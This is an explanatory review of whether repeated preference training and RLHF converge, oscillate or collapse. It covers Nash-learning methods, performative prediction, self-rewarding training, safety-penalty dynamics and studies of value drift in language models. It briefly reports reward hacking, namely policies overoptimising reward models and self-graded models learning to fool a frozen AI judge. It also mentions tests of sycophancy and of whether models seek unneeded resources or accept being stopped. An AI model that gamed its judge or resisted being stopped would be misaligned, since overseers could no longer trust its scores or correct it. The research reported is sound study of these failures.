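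Nan and colleagues tested a lighter version, DENPO, for three rounds on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With small steps, it did about as well as INPO. With steps eight times larger, INPO's win rate on Arena-Hard fell to 17.7 per cent, well below the untrained model's 36.4, while DENPO's rose to 55.1. Other models judged the final results, so DENPO's advantage doesn't depend on the training judge. The training feedback came from a single reward model, so INPO's collapse is another one without a preference cycle, this time within three rounds.

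In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) instead changed the game so that one player, the leader, answers first, and the other, the follower, sees that answer and tries to improve on it. The leader then has no reason to randomise. In the three-response game, a leader who answers a or b wins 10 per cent of the time against the best reply, and one who answers c wins 20 per cent, so the leader always answers c. The follower replies to a with b, to b with c and to c with a.

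The leader's answer alone is not guaranteed to win at least 50 per cent of the time, since a rival that always answers *a* beats it 80 per cent of the time. Users gain a useful second attempt. Suppose the population consists of three equal groups whose preferences form a cycle, and one user keeps asking for another answer. The Nash policy picks at random each time, so it finds that user's favourite within three attempts 70 per cent of the time. The follower goes around the cycle, so it always finds the favourite within three attempts.

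In a test with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the leader matched Nash-MD, and the follower's answers beat the leader's in 60.5 per cent of comparisons. In a larger test with an 8-billion-parameter model, the follower also scored higher than the leader on AlpacaEval, but it complied with checkable instructions in only 61.9 per cent of cases, compared with 71.7 per cent for the leader. Pásztor and colleagues say that only their algorithm's average policy is guaranteed to converge.

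| Method | What converges | Main assumption | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | Last policy, to the penalised equilibrium | Exact updates | Sampling from a mixture of two policies |
| INPO | Last policy, to the penalised equilibrium | Policies never differ too much in the odds they give | Lasting error from the penalty |
| COMAL | Last policy, to the true equilibrium | An equilibrium that uses every response | Solving a series of penalised games |
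| MPO | Last policy, to the true equilibrium | Each penalised game solved exactly or closely enough | Solving a series of penalised games |
| ONPO | Average policy, and the last one if the equilibrium is unique | Exact win rates | Two policies to fit per round |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Last policy, to the true equilibrium | An equilibrium that uses every response | Possibly a very long initial phase |
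| ENPO | Average or best policy, to the penalised equilibrium | A finite set of policies that contains nearly every ideal update | Fast-growing batches and a second policy |
| Leader and follower | Average policies | Policies stored as tables of probabilities | A second answer for each prompt |

Two recent proposals avoid training toward a fixed equilibrium. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) approximates the equilibrium among several sampled responses when the model answers. Huang and colleagues, who built the reward model with a cyclic part, train against a payoff that changes over time, because they think a fixed target keeps the model from benefiting fully from both parts of the reward model. Guarantees for a fixed game don't apply to their method.

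### Would a real pipeline ever meet a cycle?

Cycling may not arise in practice. Zhang and colleagues describe three rounds as typical of RLHF practice, and a pipeline that uses one fixed reward model has no preference cycle to follow. Even where developers use a preference model, the panels and judges studied so far had transitive preferences on most prompts.

A strong penalty also helps. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) proves that if preferences are weak enough, training converges even when each round jumps to the best penalised reply to the last policy. In the three-response game, if the reference is already the equilibrium and the policy starts nearby, these jumps converge when the penalty strength τ is above about 0.21 and spiral outward when it is below. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* similarly finds that repeated preference training with cyclic preferences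 is always unstable if the reference is the latest model. Developers can stabilise it by keeping the reference partly fixed, making the updates weaker, or including fewer of the model's own new responses in the data.

The penalties in published experiments are much weaker than that. Liu and colleagues set ητ to one third, so τ was about 0.033 in their stronger setting on Llama and about 0.0007 in their weaker one. Their theorem on INPO's rate of convergence requires η to be at most τ/(τ² + ½). In the stronger setting that limit is 0.067, and they used 10. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and their three-response run converged despite violating it. But when η is 150 times the limit, the theorem provides little information about the Llama experiments.

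Large steps also shorten the cycle. With iterative IPO at η = 500 and exact updates, the three-response game takes seven updates to complete a cycle instead of about 100. Starting from equal probabilities, the model almost always gives c after the first update, a after the second and third, b after the next three, and c again after the seventh. (The Llama runs also collapsed in round seven, but this is a coincidence, since their judge had no cycles.) A language model moves much less per round than these formulas imply, because one pass over 10,000 prompts at a low learning rate almost certainly doesn't reach the exact update. Nobody has measured how much less, so the number of rounds per cycle is unknown.

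The number of rounds can also be misleading, because in online reinforcement learning the policy generates new responses at every step, and a single run may contain thousands of updates. Liu and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was trained with a reference policy that was replaced with the latest policy every 400 steps, much as in COMAL. Its training relied heavily on automatic checks of mathematics and code, which score each answer separately, but the same procedure could cycle with a preference model as judge.

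Stopping early doesn't solve the problem either, because a model can still be far from equilibrium before it completes one cycle. After three of the large updates in the example, the model almost always answers a, and a rival that answers b beats it 90 per cent of the time. With so few rounds, however, developers could keep every version, and Zhang and colleagues note that developers could then deploy the mixture itself. In the example, choosing at random among the three trained versions would cut that rival's win rate to 63 per cent.

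## What happens when the feedback changes with the model?

The convergence guarantees for preference games assume that the judge stays the same from round to round. In practice, feedback often changes with the model. Annotators compare whatever the latest model writes, users get used to its style, and some models grade their own answers. Training can then swing back and forth even if nobody's preferences are cyclic.

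The simplest cause is over-correction. Suppose a chatbot refuses 8 percentage points more requests than its developers want, and each round of training removes a fraction k of the error. Then

new error = (1 − k) × old error.

| Fraction corrected, k | Error in successive rounds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8, 4, 2, 1 | Settles from one side |
| 1.5 | 8, −4, 2, −1 | Swings, but settles |
| 2 | 8, −8, 8, −8 | Swings for ever |
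| 2.5 | 8, −12, 18, −27 | Swings more and more widely |

A negative error means the chatbot refuses too little. The error shrinks only if k is between 0 and 2. Developers don't know k in advance, because it depends on how much new training data changes the model.

Delays make swings more likely. With k = 1 and no delay, one round removes the whole error. But if the developers' feedback is always one round old, they correct the current model by the previous model's error, and the errors repeat the cycle 8, 8, 0, −8, −8, 0 forever. With this delay, the swings die out only if k is below 1.

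### When does retraining settle?

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out a general condition. They study predictions that change what they predict. If a bank expects an applicant to default and therefore charges more interest, for example, the higher rate makes default more likely. Let D(θ) be the distribution of the data that people produce once a model with parameters θ is in use. Retraining then follows the rule

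θ_new = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from D(θ_old).

A model is stable if retraining returns it unchanged. Whether retraining gets there depends on three numbers:

- ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model. If the parameters move by a distance d, the data distribution moves by at most εd.
- γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum.
- β measures how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change.

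Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining two different models leaves them at most εβ/γ times as far apart as before. If

ε < γ/β,

retraining therefore converges to a single stable model from any starting point. At or beyond that threshold, it can fail to converge.

The condition matches the over-correction example if a model predicts one number θ and the loss is half the squared error, so that γ = β = 1. Retraining then sets θ to the average outcome. Suppose people act against the prediction, as drivers do when they avoid a road that an app predicts will be busy, and the average outcome is a − εθ. Each round multiplies the error by −ε, which is the same as correcting a fraction k = 1 + ε of it. The predictions swing but settle at ε = 0.5, swing for ever at ε = 1 and diverge at ε = 1.5. If people instead fulfil the prediction, as in the bank example, the average outcome is a + εθ and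 each round multiplies the error by +ε. The threshold is still ε = 1, but above it the predictions diverge in one direction instead of swinging.

Some loops have no stable model. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower, so retraining makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever. In another, the loss is linear in the model's parameter θ. Without curvature, the best θ is always at one end of its range, and retraining jumps between −1 and 1 no matter how weakly the data respond to the model. The reward term in RLHF is also linear in the policy's probabilities, but the KL penalty adds curvature.

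A stable model isn't necessarily the best one. Perdomo and colleagues describe a coin whose bias shifts towards whatever the model predicts. For one choice of parameters, retraining settles at θ = 0.25, but the loss would be lowest at θ = 0.33, because predictions further from 50% make the coin more predictable. Similarly, a chatbot could get better ratings by making its users easier to please.

*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes later extensions of the theory to reinforcement learning, to several learners at once and to populations that react to the whole history of past models. These results also require limits on how strongly the environment responds. None of this guarantees that a language model will settle, because a neural network's loss isn't strongly convex in its parameters. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points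 out that the theorem doesn't apply without strong convexity.

One practical remedy is to keep old data. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, proved that retraining converges on a broader class of problems if it also uses data from earlier rounds. In the traffic example with ε = 1.5, training only on the latest data gives errors of 8, −12, 18 and −27. Training on the data from all rounds, equally weighted, gives 8, −12, 3, 0.5 and 0.2. Fictitious play uses the same idea. Old data help less when people fulfil the predictions. With the same ε, the errors still grow, but more slowly, as 8, 12, 15 and 17.5 instead of 8, 12, 18 and 27.

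### Four rounds of RLHF

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested whether keeping old data also helps in preference training. They studied overoptimisation, where a policy's score from its reward model keeps rising while the quality that the score should measure falls. Repeating RLHF might fix this, because each new reward model learns from the latest policy's answers, or it might only replace one exploit with another in every round.

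Their policy was Pythia-410m, a small open language model. In each round, it generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters chose between them in place of a human annotator. The researchers trained a much smaller reward model, with 70 or 160 million parameters, on those choices, then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran four rounds and repeated nearly every version with eight random seeds.

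Pooling the preference data from all rounds gave the highest annotator scores. In the first round, the annotator's score for the policy fell below zero once the policy had moved far from its starting point (a KL divergence of about 200). By the fourth round, the scores stayed positive at that distance, whether the researchers pooled all the data, took a sample from every round or used only the latest data. For most methods, the gains flattened after three rounds, and every method still showed some overoptimisation.

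The benefit of pooling may come mainly from having more data. By the fourth round, the pooled set was four times as large as the latest set alone. When Wolf and colleagues mixed data from all rounds but kept the total amount the same, the result was only slightly better than with the latest data alone. The experiment therefore supports keeping old comparisons, but not necessarily because they reduce oscillation.

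Restarting the policy from the original imitation-trained model each round was the safest choice. A policy carried over from the previous round couldn't recover from early overoptimisation, and its average score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. By then it had lost much of its variety, so training had few different outputs to learn from. Starting from a point between the old and new parameters gave steady improvement, though the worst runs did not recover.

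The design could not have shown a preference cycle, because the simulated annotator never changed and gave each answer a single score, which made its preferences transitive. The comparisons did change with the policy, as in performative prediction, and the scores levelled off instead of oscillating. But there were only four rounds, and real annotators might also change their standards.

### When users' tastes follow the model

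Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, simulate users whose preferences change in response to the model. The users pick their favourites from the model's outputs, and the next version trains on those picks, possibly mixed with real data. The users' preferences then shift slightly towards what the new version produces.

If the model trains only on the outputs users pick, any output with distinct features can end up as the only one the model produces, provided it starts with a large enough share and users' taste is already close to it. With enough real data in every round, the process reaches the same end point wherever it starts.

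Wei and colleagues tested this on an image generator with ten classes of pictures. When the users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10 per cent to over 95 per cent in 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cats became dominant instead. When 90 per cent of the training data was real pictures, the classes stayed close to equal whichever one users initially preferred.

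Repeated selection was enough to produce the lock-in, even though users' tastes barely changed. Their taste moved only 1 per cent of the way towards the model's output per round, so at least 82 per cent of the original preference remained after 20 rounds. The theorem doesn't explain the stable runs. At the experiment's setting for how strictly users choose, it guarantees a single end point only if the model's own outputs make up less than one training example in ten billion, but in the experiment they made up one in ten. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their constants describe the worst case.

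They also assume in their main model that people come to like what they see more of. If users instead got tired of aeroplanes as they saw more of them, their feedback would favour aeroplanes less, and the shares could swing back and forth.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) reports that conversations in WildChat, a collection of real users' chatbot exchanges, lost conceptual diversity when new model versions came out. The paper describes this as partial support for the idea that people and models reinforce each other's beliefs.

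### Training on a model's own outputs

Developers can also train a new model on an older model's outputs, without human involvement. Iterated learning, a theory that began in research on how languages evolve, describes chains in which each learner gets its data from the previous learner and produces data for the next. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) recounts Griffiths and Kalish's 2007 proof that a chain of Bayesian learners converges to their prior, which is what they believed before they saw any data.

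Suppose each learner must infer whether the previous writer is formal or casual. A formal writer produces a formal sentence 90 per cent of the time and a casual writer 10 per cent. Each learner starts out 80 per cent sure that the writer is formal, reads one sentence, updates by Bayes' rule, picks a style at random with the resulting probabilities and writes a sentence for the next learner. If the first writer is casual, the chance that a later one is formal rises to 37, 57 and 68 per cent over three generations. It approaches 80 per cent, the learners' prior, whichever style the first writer had.

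The gap to 80 per cent shrinks by nearly half each generation, and the chain never overshoots. The speed depends on how much data each learner sees. With ten sentences instead of one, the same change would take hundreds of generations.

People behave much like this in the laboratory. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* describes an experiment in which each participant in a chain learned a relationship between two quantities from the previous participant's answers. Whatever relationship a chain started with, it ended up with a rising straight line within one to four generations. Text also drifts when language models pass it along a chain. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) found that its toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length tend towards particular values, which depend on the model and the instructions. But language models aren't exact Bayesian learners, and *Eliciting the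 Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) warns that repeated training can make them forget rare events altogether, a problem known as model collapse.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether such chains strengthen a model's character traits. They gave each model one of seven traits, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism and a low opinion of humanity, and trained each new version on its predecessor's outputs. When every version started from the original model, the traits mostly persisted or faded. A trait grew by at least 15 points out of 100 in only 12 of 270 runs on free-form documents.

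The exceptions were fragile. One model became more superstitious when the researchers had used 24 examples to create the trait, but when they used 26, the trait almost vanished by the sixth cycle. Larger amounts of data preserved traits better, in one case for at least 20 cycles. This fits iterated-learning theory, in which more data per generation slows the drift back to the prior.

Preference training gave a different result. Roe and colleagues used DPO to make each version favour the latest model's answers over the original model's, and continued from the latest version every time. Traits then grew reliably, in some runs until they reached an extreme, and sentences became short and repetitive. Restarting from the original model in every cycle mostly prevented these changes, much as it prevented lasting damage in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. A swing was very unlikely in this set-up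 because every comparison rewarded moving further from the original. The results show what would happen if users always preferred the newer style, but they don't establish whether real users have that preference.

### Models that grade themselves

In self-rewarding training, the model writes several answers to each prompt, grades them and trains on the grades. The new version then writes and grades the next set, so an error in the model's judgement can affect both its answers and its later grading.

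Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analysed a simple version in which an answer's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it. Each round maximises this reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from the current model. If the penalty has a weight of 1, the exact solution is

π_new(y) ∝ π(y)².

Suppose a model gives three answers with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. The first answer's probability rises to 66 per cent after one round, 87 per cent after two and 98 per cent after three. If the first answer is correct, the model has improved a great deal without outside help. If the second answer is correct, its probability has fallen from 30 per cent to less than 2. The order of the answers never changes, so this process can't oscillate.

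Fu and colleagues proved that the influence of a poor starting model fades exponentially over the rounds. They measure how poor the start is by how little probability the model gives to its most likely answer. The theorem therefore shows that an unsure model becomes confident and consistent, but it does not show that training corrects a model whose most likely answer is wrong. It also assumes that this answer stays more probable than the alternatives by a minimum margin throughout training.

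Experiments on reasoning problems show that rewards based on a model's own outputs can improve performance at first and later damage it. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) rewarded answers that agreed with the model's other attempts. Early results were comparable to training on the correct answers, but the model later learned to be consistent instead of correct, which put it at risk of collapse. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared many rewards based on the model's confidence or agreement among its answers. Performance rose and then fell with all of them, and the timing of the collapse depended mainly on the starting model rather than on technical settings. Training on small, specialised sets of problems avoided the collapse.

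The results also depend on the subject. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), rewarding confidence led to collapse in every setting, and majority voting worked only for models already specialised in mathematics. These findings apply to problems with checkable answers. He et al. explicitly exclude self-grading on general requests, where no one can check the grade against a correct answer.

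Some of the trouble comes from models overrating their own work. *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) had models criticise and revise their answers up to ten times without any training, and their ratings of the results rose much faster than the quality. Using a separate but fixed judge doesn't solve the problem, because the model learns to fool it. *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (2025) observed this with a frozen AI judge. Retraining the judge alongside the model greatly reduced the exploitation, and the study recommends adding a small amount of real data late in training.

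Outside information helps more generally. He and colleagues found that performance kept improving, instead of collapsing as usual, when the model had a way to check its answers that was easier than finding them. Another approach compares the model's answers with a fixed set written by experts. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a game between the model and a reward meant to distinguish its answers from the experts', and analyses when the game converges. The paper measures convergence by the average policy, so the current policy could still swing.

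These studies of AI feedback found early improvement, collapse and growing self-bias, but none reported oscillation. Self-grading mostly reinforces what the model already does, so drift and collapse are more likely than oscillation. A single rise and fall in a score isn't an oscillation unless the earlier behaviour comes back. But the studies mostly tracked average scores, which wouldn't show a swing between two styles that score equally well.

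Training can also collapse when the feedback comes from outside judges. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves that repeated preference training can collapse onto extreme policies when preferences follow one clear ranking, the updates are aggressive, and most of the data come from the current model.

### Safety penalties that rise and fall

Oscillation is a more familiar problem when training has to balance two goals. For example, developers may want a chatbot to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harmfulness below a limit. A common method subtracts a penalty with an adjustable weight, λ, from the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, compares λ to a price for breaking the limit. λ rises while average harmfulness is above the limit and falls while it is below.

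This turns training into a game between the policy and the penalty weight, and simple updates can circle the solution, as in the xy game. The model is not cautious enough while the weight is low. The weight then rises too far before the model adjusts, and the model becomes too cautious until the weight falls again. These swings happen within a single training run, not between released versions.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) shows this with a model that can give only two answers. The risky answer earns a reward of 1 and the cautious one 0, and the limit allows the risky answer 30 per cent of the time. The starting model is already at this limit, which is also the best solution, and a weak KL penalty pulls the policy back towards it. At λ = 1, the constraint penalty exactly cancels the risky answer's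 advantage.

With a step size of 0.6, the usual updates kept oscillating. If λ starts at zero and both sides update at the same time, the formulas give the following swing:

| Update | Share of risky answers | Price λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0 |
| 6 | 82% | 1.1 |
| 12 | 18% | 2.3 |
| 18 | 0.8% | 1.5 |
| 24 | 1.5% | 0.4 |
| 30 | 34% | 0 |

By the sixth update, the penalty on risky answers is already high enough, but it keeps rising because the share of risky answers is still far above the limit. After 30 updates, the model is nearly back where it started, and the cycle begins again. Close to the solution, the swings die out if the step size is below about 0.24, or if each step updates the policy first and then the penalty.

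Li and colleagues' remedy is the optimistic method that also converges in the xy game. It updates the price using twice the current violation of the limit minus the previous one. If the violation has just fallen from 0.4 to 0.3, the method updates the price as though the violation were already 0.2, so the price rises more slowly. This method converged in the two-answer example. Li and colleagues proved that the current policy and price approach the solution at a linear rate when the method can set each answer's probability directly. For neural networks, they proved only that training reaches a neighbourhood of the solution, whose size depends on the errors in the updates.

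They then tested the method on a version of Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, using about 27,000 training prompts. The optimistic version met the safety limit and kept competitive rewards, while the usual version ended up less safe. However, they chose large steps to make the usual version unstable, so the test doesn't show how often ordinary training swings. They also used the optimistic formula only to update the weight on the safety penalty, whereas the theorem assumes predictions for both the model and that weight. The same reward and safety models supplied both the training signal and the final scores.

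Engineers have long used similar corrections to stop thermostats and motors from overshooting. In 2020, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel applied one, called PID control, to safety penalties in reinforcement learning. It sets the penalty weight from the total violation so far, the current violation and the direction of change. The optimistic formula includes part of this correction, because its extra terms add up over time to the current violation. The problem isn't fully solved, though. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this instability a widely recognised problem even with a single penalty weight, and found it harder to control when a neural network sets a separate penalty weight for each situation.

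Published runs on language models don't always oscillate. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), the penalty weight rose while the model was over its limit and fell once the model complied. The run started from an already trained model and lasted only 20 steps, so we can't tell whether the rise and fall would have repeated.

Another solution is to keep the penalty weight fixed. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that the usual guarantees for adjustable weights hold only for the average policy. It proposes a penalty with a constant weight that applies only when the model is over the limit. In the two-answer example, any weight above 1 works. Giving the risky answer more often increases the reward up to the 30 per cent limit, and beyond that the penalty grows faster than the reward. The policy therefore has a single fixed objective, but the developers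 have to choose a large enough weight in advance.

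## Do a model's values settle during training?

To find out whether a model's values settle, researchers have to put the same questions to successive saved versions and compare the answers, because average scores can't show this. They can ask contested questions, such as whether a country should stop immigration, and record which side the model takes. They can also make it choose between two outcomes, or send it harmful requests and count refusals. "Values" here means only the stable tendencies in these responses.

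A model's answers vary from one run to the next, so a difference between two versions doesn't by itself show that the model's values changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) therefore compared two samples from the same unchanged model to measure how much they differ by chance. To find the smallest shift the test could detect, Kaplan then fine-tuned two small models on medical advice, varying the share that was harmful. The test had 35 harmful requests and 60 questions, each in six wordings, about whether a model seeks resources it doesn't need and whether it accepts being stopped. It reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points. Most of the noise came from the models rather than the AI judge, so adding questions would improve the test more than using a better judge.

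"Settling" can mean that further training leaves a model's answers unchanged. It can also mean that runs with different random seeds, training methods or model families end up with the same answers. Neither implies the other, since two runs could each stop changing but with different answers, and two model families could give the same answers while both were still changing.

### When do models acquire their stances?

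In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the stances of four models through training, two from the Llama-3 family and two from Qwen-3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models first with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, and then with preference training. Each saved version answered 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, five times each. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that an answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic.

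Let v(s) be the average probability of stance s on one topic. Drift magnitude is the change over a stage of training:

M(s) = v_end(s) − v_start(s).

Drift time is the share of the stage's training steps that pass before v(s) enters the 95 per cent confidence interval of its highest or lowest value.

When the smallest Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, its neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points. The drift time was 0.09, so most of this change happened in the first tenth of training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, it hardly became more neutral, but its support for immigration rose by 15 percentage points. The training data explain much of the difference. About 72 per cent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, while 67 per cent of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

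Drift magnitude and drift time can't show on their own that a value has settled. If support rose from 30 to 60 per cent and fell back to 30, the drift magnitude would be zero, and the drift time would give only the point when support first came near its peak. Showing that a value has settled also requires looking at the versions of the model in between. Bhatia and colleagues saved a version every 100 or 500 steps during fine-tuning, and they describe stances during preference training as stable apart from minor fluctuations.

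They conclude that supervised fine-tuning largely sets a model's values and that later preference training rarely changes them. Some of their figures are less clear-cut. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of neutral answers when they trained on UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset. PPO is the reinforcement-learning method commonly used in RLHF, and SimPO is a relative of DPO that doesn't use a reference policy.

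| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −5 | −13 | −10 |
| Immigration | −10 | −12 | −17 |
| Climate change | −18 | −10 | −24 |

A fall of 24 points is hard to call minimal, and neutral answers became rarer in all nine cases. With PPO and SimPO, nearly all of the change was towards support. With DPO, about half of the change on abortion was towards opposition, as was most of the change on the other two topics. If these runs started from the Llama model trained on WildChat, as the ones plotted in the paper did, preference training undid between a quarter and nearly half of the earlier shift towards neutrality on immigration. The direction changed between two stages with different data, so this isn't evidence of a cycle.

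Bhatia and colleagues suggest that preference training has little effect on a model's values because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets take similar stances. The answers differ mostly in style, such as length and tone. A model's style could therefore keep changing over many rounds of training while its stances stayed much the same.

### The same preferences, different algorithms

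To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues had another model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. In one set of runs they labelled the supportive answers as preferred, and in the other they reversed the labels.

PPO barely changed the smallest Llama model's stance on immigration. Support changed by 0 points with one set of labels and by −2 with the other. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small effect to the KL penalty, and a weaker penalty allowed larger changes. DPO raised support by 53 points when the labels favoured it. When the labels favoured opposition, DPO moved the model towards opposition but didn't make it the most common stance. SimPO raised support by 15 points. Its training signal fades once the preferred answer is more likely than the rejected one by a fixed margin.

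A model's final values therefore depend on the algorithm even when the preference data are identical. A method that moves stances as far as DPO did could also move them back if the next round's annotators preferred the opposite stances. Bhatia and colleagues didn't test this, because every run went through the pipeline only once. They also fixed the preference data in advance, so changes in the model couldn't change the feedback. Their experiments provide little evidence on whether values would oscillate over repeated rounds of RLHF.

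### How much does a model's history matter?

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, come closer to a test of repeated training. They used survey questions on which the majority answers of two groups differ, such as Democrats and Republicans, and varied each group's share of the training examples from 0 to 100 per cent. They scored a model by

agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂),

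where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of its answers that match each group's majority. A score of 0.5 means that it agrees with both groups equally often.

Researchers first used supervised fine-tuning to make eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B, whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. A second round of fine-tuning brought every version to 0.5 when between 40 and 60 per cent of the new examples favoured Democrats. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), balanced data left each version close to where it had started, and a strongly partisan version needed a clear majority of opposing examples to reach 0.5. In some training sequences that included GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares the rewards of several sampled answers, no mix of examples could restore balance from certain starting points. Two models whose final training uses the same data can therefore still disagree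 because of what they learned earlier.

A preference was also easier to change if later training had already reversed it once. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the finished models on the other party's answers and counted how many answers switched sides. In models trained in two stages, 35 to 37 per cent switched if the model's partisan preference had already reversed, compared with 20 to 26 per cent if it had not. In models trained in three stages, the figures were 62 to 83 per cent and 25 to 28 per cent. If feedback alternated between two sides, each reversal might make the next one easier, although nobody tested such a sequence.

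On questions that the training examples covered, models that answered directly were also more one-sided than the mixture of examples they had learned from. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers stayed close to that mixture. If developers trained each new model on the previous one's direct answers, its values would move further in the same direction each time, so they would drift rather than cycle.

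### Are a model's preferences coherent?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's choices are consistent with each other. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and had them choose between the two by answering "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, repeated the questions, and fitted a score (a "utility") to each outcome, with random variation around it.

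The researchers then sampled groups of three outcomes and estimated how often the choices formed a cycle. The rate fell sharply as models became larger and more capable, to below 1 per cent in the largest. The fitted scores also predicted larger models' choices better than those of smaller models. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60 per cent of the time.

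Coherent preferences can still change during training, though. One saved version of a model could rank A above B above C, and the next could rank C above A above B, without a cycle in either ranking. The low rate of cycles therefore shows that a model is consistent at one point in training, but it doesn't rule out oscillation between versions.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, replicated the coherence result in seven newer models. A single ranking predicted 94 per cent of the choices not used to fit it. They then told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, translation or other text won a competition. Judges preferred texts written for a highly ranked outcome to those written for a low-ranked one 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to do well raised the figure to 76.8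 per cent. The choices are consistent but may reveal little about what affects a model's work.

One ranking can predict which option a model usually picks and still get the probabilities wrong, so the 94 per cent is compatible with Chawla and colleagues' finding that many models seem to mix several rankings. On moral dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B behaved as though it had one ranking and DeepSeek-R1 14B as though it had nearly five. When a model mixes rankings, a small change in their weights could move the probability of a choice from 52 to 48 per cent and reverse the model's usual answer. Comparing probabilities between versions is therefore a better way to look for oscillation than counting reversals, which would exaggerate small changes.

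### Answers that change with the question

In Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), *AI Revealed Preferences*, 20 models chose between tasks and then had to start the one they chose. More capable models again had fewer cycles. When the models chose which question to answer, the correlation between capability and cycles was −0.67. But when they liked both options equally, six of the models chose the option in one particular position at least 76 per cent of the time. Without those six, the correlation was −0.60. On professional tasks, it was only −0.25 after a similar exclusion, which could easily be chance.

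Wang and colleagues reply that the full results are more representative, since circular choices are incoherent whatever causes them. That is reasonable for measuring coherence. But the cause matters when measuring change during training, because a new position bias could alter many answers without changing the model's values. Mazeika and colleagues partly avoid this problem by presenting the options in both orders, which makes a pure position bias look like indifference.

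Wording and format need similar checks. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares the principles that models state with the choices they make as the wording and details of a case change. Wang and colleagues object that these cases are still hypothetical, so they had models do the tasks in their own study. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) tests models on actions based on six moral concerns, presented one at a time, in pairs, in threes and all together. Even capable models can be inconsistent in some settings. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found cycles in models' judgements of long answers, at rates of 4.7 per cent for GPT-4o and 15.3 per cent for Gemini-2.5.

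Reasoning before answering can almost completely hide a change that training has made to a model. Kaplan trained a reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice that was up to three-quarters harmful. When it reasoned first, its answers looked the same as those of a model trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, its answers shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless text still seemed to hide about half as much of the shift as real reasoning did. If researchers tested successive versions of a model with different reasoning settings, a tendency could therefore seem to disappear and return although it had been present throughout.

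### Do different models end up with similar values?

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar scores, including across model families. They suspect this is because the models' training data overlap. Wang and colleagues also found agreement between models, but the amount depended on the task. The typical rank correlation between two models was 0.79 for types of question and only 0.5 to 0.6 for sectors of professional work, where several pairs hardly agreed. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that the values of GPT, Qwen and Llama models became more tightly clustered over successive generations, and that instruction tuning changed their direction. These studies compare finished models, so they don't show whether any one model's values had stopped changing.

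There is less evidence about random seeds. Liu and colleagues repeated the training with two more seeds and still found that models exaggerated the imbalance in their data. This shows that the overall effect is robust to the choice of seed, but models trained with different seeds could still disagree on individual questions.

### Do old values come back?

No published study seems to have tested whether a model's earlier values return over many rounds of training. Roe and colleagues came closest, with chains of models in which each version learned from the previous version's outputs. But they had planted the traits they tracked, and they used no human feedback in the chains.

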